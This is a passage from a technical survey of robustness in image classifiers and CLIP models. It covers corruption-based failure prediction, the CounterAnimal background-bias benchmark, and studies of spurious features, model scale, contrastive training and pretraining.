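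Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, asked the narrower question of whether synthetic corruptions can reveal which pictures a given classifier will get wrong after a real camera has photographed them. Their 44 classifiers included models trained on captions, on labels and on images alone. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen and photographed under 54 conditions, or printed and photographed under 162 conditions.

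For each classifier, the method works as follows:

1. Keep only the original photographs that the classifier gets right.
2. Make 18 corrupted versions of each one, using nine types of corruption at two strengths.
3. Average the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class over the 18 versions.
4. Rank the photographs from the lowest average to the highest, so that the riskiest come first.
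5. Check the riskiest 20% against the real camera pictures, and count what share of all the failures they include.

The table gives the results for mild conditions, which Wei and colleagues define as those where the classifiers average at least 40% accuracy. Choosing 20% at random would find about 20% of the failures.

| Failures found by testing the riskiest 20% | Screens (%) | Prints (%) |
|---|---|---|
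| Ranked by response to corruptions | 67 | 45 |
| Ranked by confidence on the original photograph | 58 | 36 |
| Ranked by response to 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60 | 37 |

Synthetic corruptions therefore help predict failures with real cameras, but most of the predictive power comes from the classifier's ordinary confidence, which is enough to identify 58% and 36% of failures. Adding the corruptions raises each figure by nine points and requires running the classifier 18 more times per photograph. The comparison with geometric and brightness changes uses the same number of runs, so the gain does not come just from averaging more predictions. However, the corruptions also differ from those changes in strength, and it is unclear how much that matters.

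The corruption score helps identify which individual photographs are fragile, not just which classes, such as dogs, are difficult. When Wei and colleagues gave each photograph the score of another photograph from the same class, the ranking became much less useful. The probability that a photograph that fails ranks as riskier than one that survives, where 0.5 is chance, fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints.

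It stops working on prints photographed under extreme camera conditions, where average accuracy is below 20% and the same probability was 0.512. Even under mild conditions, testing a fifth of the prints misses more than half of the failures. All the results come from one pool of photographs and camera set-ups, and people have not yet checked that the objects in the rephotographed pictures are still recognisable.

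These findings support using ordinary corruptions to decide which pictures to test first with a real camera. They do not apply to LAION-C's distortions, which Wei and colleagues did not test, or to choosing between classifiers. The two purposes of an artificial test also conflict, because the more closely a distortion resembles what cameras produce, the more likely it is to be in web training data already. The distortions least likely to be there may have little to do with any camera.

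## CounterAnimal: animals photographed against unusual backgrounds

A model can struggle with drawings and artificial distortions because its training data contains few of them, but it can also make mistakes because one pattern is too common in web data. Most online photographs of polar bears show them on snow, so a model can learn to match the caption "polar bear" partly by recognising snow. Snow is then a spurious feature, something that usually appears with the right answer in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A model that relies on snow is more likely to misidentify a polar bear on grass.

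Spurious features can be other objects in the picture as well as backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a CLIP model's accuracy on baby pacifiers dropped by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture. Backgrounds are the easiest case to test, because researchers can paste the same object onto different backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset does this with cut-out birds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land.

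CLIP uses backgrounds when it classifies images. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether it relies on them more than ImageNet-trained classifiers do, using a set of unedited photographs called CounterAnimal. (They are a different group from Wang, Jia and colleagues, who tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts.)

### How the photographs were chosen

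Wang and colleagues built the test set in four steps:

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of many ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
2. They removed mislabelled or damaged photographs, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or too small.
3. They labelled each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky, road or one of several other types.
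4. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal if accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds.

CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 animals, divided into two groups by background. The common group shows each animal against the background where the model used to select the photographs was most accurate, and the counter group shows it against the background where that model was least accurate. The final paper calls these groups easy and hard. There are 7,174 common photographs and 5,926 counter photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

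### CLIP and ImageNet classifiers

| Accuracy averaged over 45 animals (%) | Common | Counter | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selecting model) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
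| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Every model is less accurate on the counter group than on the common group. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 are almost equally accurate on the common group, but the ImageNet model is 4.7 points better on the counter group. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, by contrast, CLIP had a large lead over ImageNet models with similar or higher ImageNet accuracy.

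The difference is smaller for CLIP models trained on carefully filtered data. The DataComp model is 1.6 points behind ConvNeXt-L on the counter group. The best CLIP model in the study, a ViT-H/14 trained on 5 billion filtered pairs, beats ConvNeXt-L by 2.2 points.

### The effect of selecting with CLIP

One objection to CounterAnimal is that its photographs were selected because they misled a CLIP model. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias because it was built from a ResNet-50's mistakes. Chance also exaggerates the selecting model's drop in accuracy. Each background typically has about 100 photographs, which gives measured accuracy a standard error of up to 5 points, so some animals could pass the 5% threshold by luck. Hyenas may be one example, since the selecting model was 10 points less accurate on hyenas on roads than on grass, while OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was 3 points more accurate.

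Wang and colleagues reply that they deliberately biased the test towards CLIP to find the spurious features that CLIP models learn. Other CLIP models also lose accuracy on it, so the drop is not specific to one model. To see how much the selection mattered, they repeated the process with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in step 4 and called the result CounterAnimal-I.

| Drop from common to counter (points) | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
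|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The ranking now favours CLIP, but the average drops over the two test sets are nearly the same, at 14.6 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 14.2 for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16. The claim that ImageNet models are more robust therefore holds only for the backgrounds that mislead CLIP. The claim appears without that restriction on the project page, titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, but the paper limits it to the correlations that CounterAnimal captures.

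Wang and colleagues conclude from CounterAnimal-I that the two kinds of model learn very different spurious features, but their examples suggest more overlap. They list the backgrounds of nine animals that appear in both sets. Eight have the same common background in both, while seven have different counter backgrounds. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) likewise found that 89 varied models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

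The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues selected the photographs using a single prompt template, and they acknowledge that their procedure overfitted mainly to the prompt. Averaging over OpenAI's 80 templates reduced the drop for the model used in selection from 30.2 points to 23.5. It also reduced the ImageNet ViT-B/16's lead over OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on the counter group from 4.7 points to 1.8.

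### What else changes with the background

Photographs of an animal against different backgrounds usually differ in other ways too. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) points out that birds in the sky are usually in flight, farther away and in a different pose from birds on the ground. It also finds that many animals in the counter group are camouflaged, and that the dataset contains duplicates and pictures with no visible animal.

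Wang and colleagues checked whether the common backgrounds are also common online by looking at the 100 images in LAION-5B that best matched each animal's name. The common background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals they list. For polar bears, they counted 17 pictures on snow and one on grass. Arctic foxes are an exception, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass. The selecting model's accuracy on them still fell from 67% on snow to 26% on grass. Arctic foxes are white in winter and brown in summer, so their appearance often changes along with the background.

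*Concept Regions Matter* tried to measure how many errors the background causes. It groups the patches of a picture into regions, hides each region from CLIP's encoder in turn, and records how much the match with the predicted class weakens. An error counts as background-driven if the important regions lie mostly outside the animal. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the counter group, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore account for roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. In about 60% of the errors, CLIP confused the animal with a similar-looking one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

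This method probably undercounts the influence of backgrounds. Suppose snow normally helps a model choose "polar bear" over "brown bear". On grass, the model must rely on the bear alone and may choose wrongly. The method would count this as an error about the animal, although the missing snow caused it. CounterAnimal's gap is therefore an upper estimate of background reliance, and these percentages are a lower estimate.

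### Tests that did not select images by CLIP's errors

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) made a fairer comparison, between 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 models without image-text pretraining. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation photographs by visual factors such as pose, background and colour. For each factor, they measured effective robustness on the photographs with that label, using accuracy on all the photographs as the reference.

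| Zero-shot CLIP compared with the other models | Visual factors |
|---|---|
| More robust | subcategory, smaller objects, larger objects, colour, shape, texture |
| Similar | background |
| Less robust | pose, partial view |

In ImageNet-X, CLIP follows the same trend on backgrounds as the other models. This agrees with the average over the two versions of CounterAnimal and suggests that web-scale training neither removes background shortcuts nor makes them unusually strong. But ImageNet-X uses photographs from the same source as the ImageNet models' training data, so it cannot show how CLIP or the ImageNet models handle backgrounds that ImageNet lacks.

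The result on pose may help explain CounterAnimal. If CLIP is relatively weak on unusual poses, and many counter photographs show animals in unusual poses, CLIP would do worse on them even if it ignored the background. Nobody has tested this directly. Tu and colleagues suspect that the image alterations used in CLIP's training improved its performance on some factors but worsened it on others. The pose result seems to conflict with CLIP's high accuracy on ObjectNet, whose objects appear at odd angles, but ObjectNet changes rooms, viewpoints and types of object together, so accuracy on it doesn't isolate the effect of pose.

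Robustness to each factor also depends on the training data. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than OpenAI's models, which were more robust to variation in background and pose. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, repeated the comparison with 84 zero-shot CLIP models and found the same pattern. Changing the prompts did not alter robustness to these factors, and no fine-tuning method improved it consistently.

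How well CLIP does in two other papers depends on the measure. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP better than linear classifiers at telling real members of a class from images that only share a spurious feature. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding noise to the background of loggerhead turtle photographs lowered accuracy by 53.8 points for CLIP's ViT-B/32, 30.8 for a standard ViT-B/32 and 73.8 for a ResNet-50. This test covers only one animal, and background noise can disturb a model in ways other than hiding a cue.

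*Concept Regions Matter* also introduced COVAR, a test set built without reference to any model's errors. An image-editing model took the objects from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes and placed each object against 20 backgrounds, giving 33,000 pictures. CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the editing may account for part of the loss. The comparison includes only CLIP-style models.

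Further changes to the same pictures had larger effects than most changes of background. The accuracy of a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B fell from 62.2% to 32.6% when the object's size changed and to 30.3% when the viewpoint changed. Changing the size raised the share of errors caused by the background from 15.7% to 30.2%. Changing the viewpoint barely affected that share, so sensitivity to viewpoint seems to be a separate weakness from reliance on the background.

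### Larger models and better data

Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for ViT-L/14, and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest model. They report that the advantage remains when they measure effective robustness.

Much of the smaller accuracy drop in larger models comes from their higher accuracy overall. The odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 2.4 from the common group to the counter group for both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and by 2.1 for ViT-bigG/14. A larger model makes fewer mistakes in both groups, but unfamiliar backgrounds multiply its odds of error by almost as much as a smaller model's.

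The amount of data made little difference. Training ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, with about five times as many pairs, reduced the accuracy drop only from 17.6 points to 16.0. Training on DataComp-1B, which has fewer pairs than LAION-2B, reduced it to 9.4. More pages from the same web contain the same proportion of polar bears on snow, so the small effect of dataset size is what one would expect if the proportions cause the problem. It is less clear why DataComp's filtering helps. The filters were not designed to balance backgrounds, and the DataComp model is also more accurate on the common group.

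### Multimodal language models

Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which connect an image encoder to a language model. They asked each model for the main object in each picture and measured the probability it assigned to each of 20 candidate names. MiniGPT-4 scored 48.0% on the common group and 39.7% on the counter group, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.1% and 30.1%. With the same 20 candidates, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 86.4% and 72.1%. The drops for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 are smaller, but this is hardly an advantage given their low accuracy.

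Such models do better in later comparisons on ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures that includes unusual backgrounds. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* found that LLaVA could do better than CLIP alone on difficult categories. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, list LLaVA-1.5 at 73.3% on the background pictures. They got 78.5% from SigLIP by cutting out the object before classifying it. But choosing the right object is still difficult, and one of their methods uses the correct label to choose it. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 both date from 2023, so we can't infer much about current systems from these scores.

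### Does the contrastive objective help?

Xue and colleagues had argued that matching images with captions makes a model rely less on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues analyse a similar mathematical model and reach a less hopeful conclusion. Each picture has an animal feature with variance v and a background feature of strength m, which agrees with the class in a share p of the training pictures. The trained model's score for a class is approximately

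(1 + v) × animal + (2mp − 1) × background

With m = 1, this is the formula of Xue and colleagues. If v is 1 and p is close to 1, the animal has a weight of 2, and the background has a weight of 1 when m = 1, 2 when m = 1.5 and 3 when m = 2. In a picture with a misleading background, the two terms have opposite signs, so the model is wrong at least half the time when m is 1.5 or more. The two theories are compatible because captions can protect a model from weak background cues but not from strong ones.

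The theorem doesn't compare CLIP with a classifier trained on labels, so it doesn't show that the contrastive objective adds no robustness. Wang and colleagues tested whether it adds any by fine-tuning CLIP on ColoredCOCO, which has nine kinds of object. Each kind was assigned a background colour, which appeared in 80% of its training pictures. The test pictures had other background colours.

| Accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) | Familiar colours | Changed colours |
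|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Fine-tuned as an ordinary classifier | 94.8 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuned with captions naming the object | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuned with captions naming object and colour | 97.1 | 1.7 |

Models fine-tuned on captions naming only the object did somewhat better here, but with a ResNet-50 encoder they scored 0.8%, worse than the ordinary classifier's 5.3%, so the objective did not reliably protect against the bias. The colours hardly affected zero-shot CLIP, so the fine-tuning data introduced this bias.

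### Failures that pretraining can and cannot reduce

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two reasons why a fine-tuned model fails. It may have to extrapolate, for example from daytime photographs to night ones. Or its tuning data may be biased, even though it contains every kind of picture the model will be used on. If 90% of the cats in the tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, a classifier that uses only the setting is right 90% of the time. If the proportions reverse, it is right 10% of the time, even though the kinds of picture are the same.

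Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias. They prove it for logistic regression, where gradient descent ends at

final weights = weights set by the tuning data + untouched part of the starting weights

Fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged in directions along which the tuning data does not vary. Pretraining changes only the starting weights, so it can affect the model's predictions on new kinds of images but not on kinds the tuning data covers.

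Experiments on real networks are mostly consistent with this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, one of them CLIP, on altered versions of ImageNet. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when a colour tint was correlated with particular classes in the fine-tuning data but not in the test data. It gave a substantial amount when the tint appeared only in the test data, or when the test images were upside down. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet, the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 1.8 points, while some of them gained much more on ImageNet-Sketch.

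Fine-tuning on a small amount of unbiased data can correct biases that pretraining does not. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier of hair colour can use gender as a shortcut. CLIP's ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then took 32 photographs of women and made a copy of each with only the hair colour switched. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on these 64 images gave high accuracy and more robustness than fine-tuning on the full dataset. Models trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach comparable accuracy. Pretraining made up for gaps in the small set, for example by enabling the model to classify men's hair after fine-tuning only on women.

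The rule concerns fine-tuning, but it may also explain why zero-shot CLIP fails on some of CounterAnimal. Photos of polar bears on grass exist on the web but are rare, so web captions are a biased training set, and collecting more of them does not change the proportions. Researchers still use CounterAnimal to study such biases. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains classifiers on pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, always showing each animal on its own background, and then tests them mainly with the backgrounds swapped.
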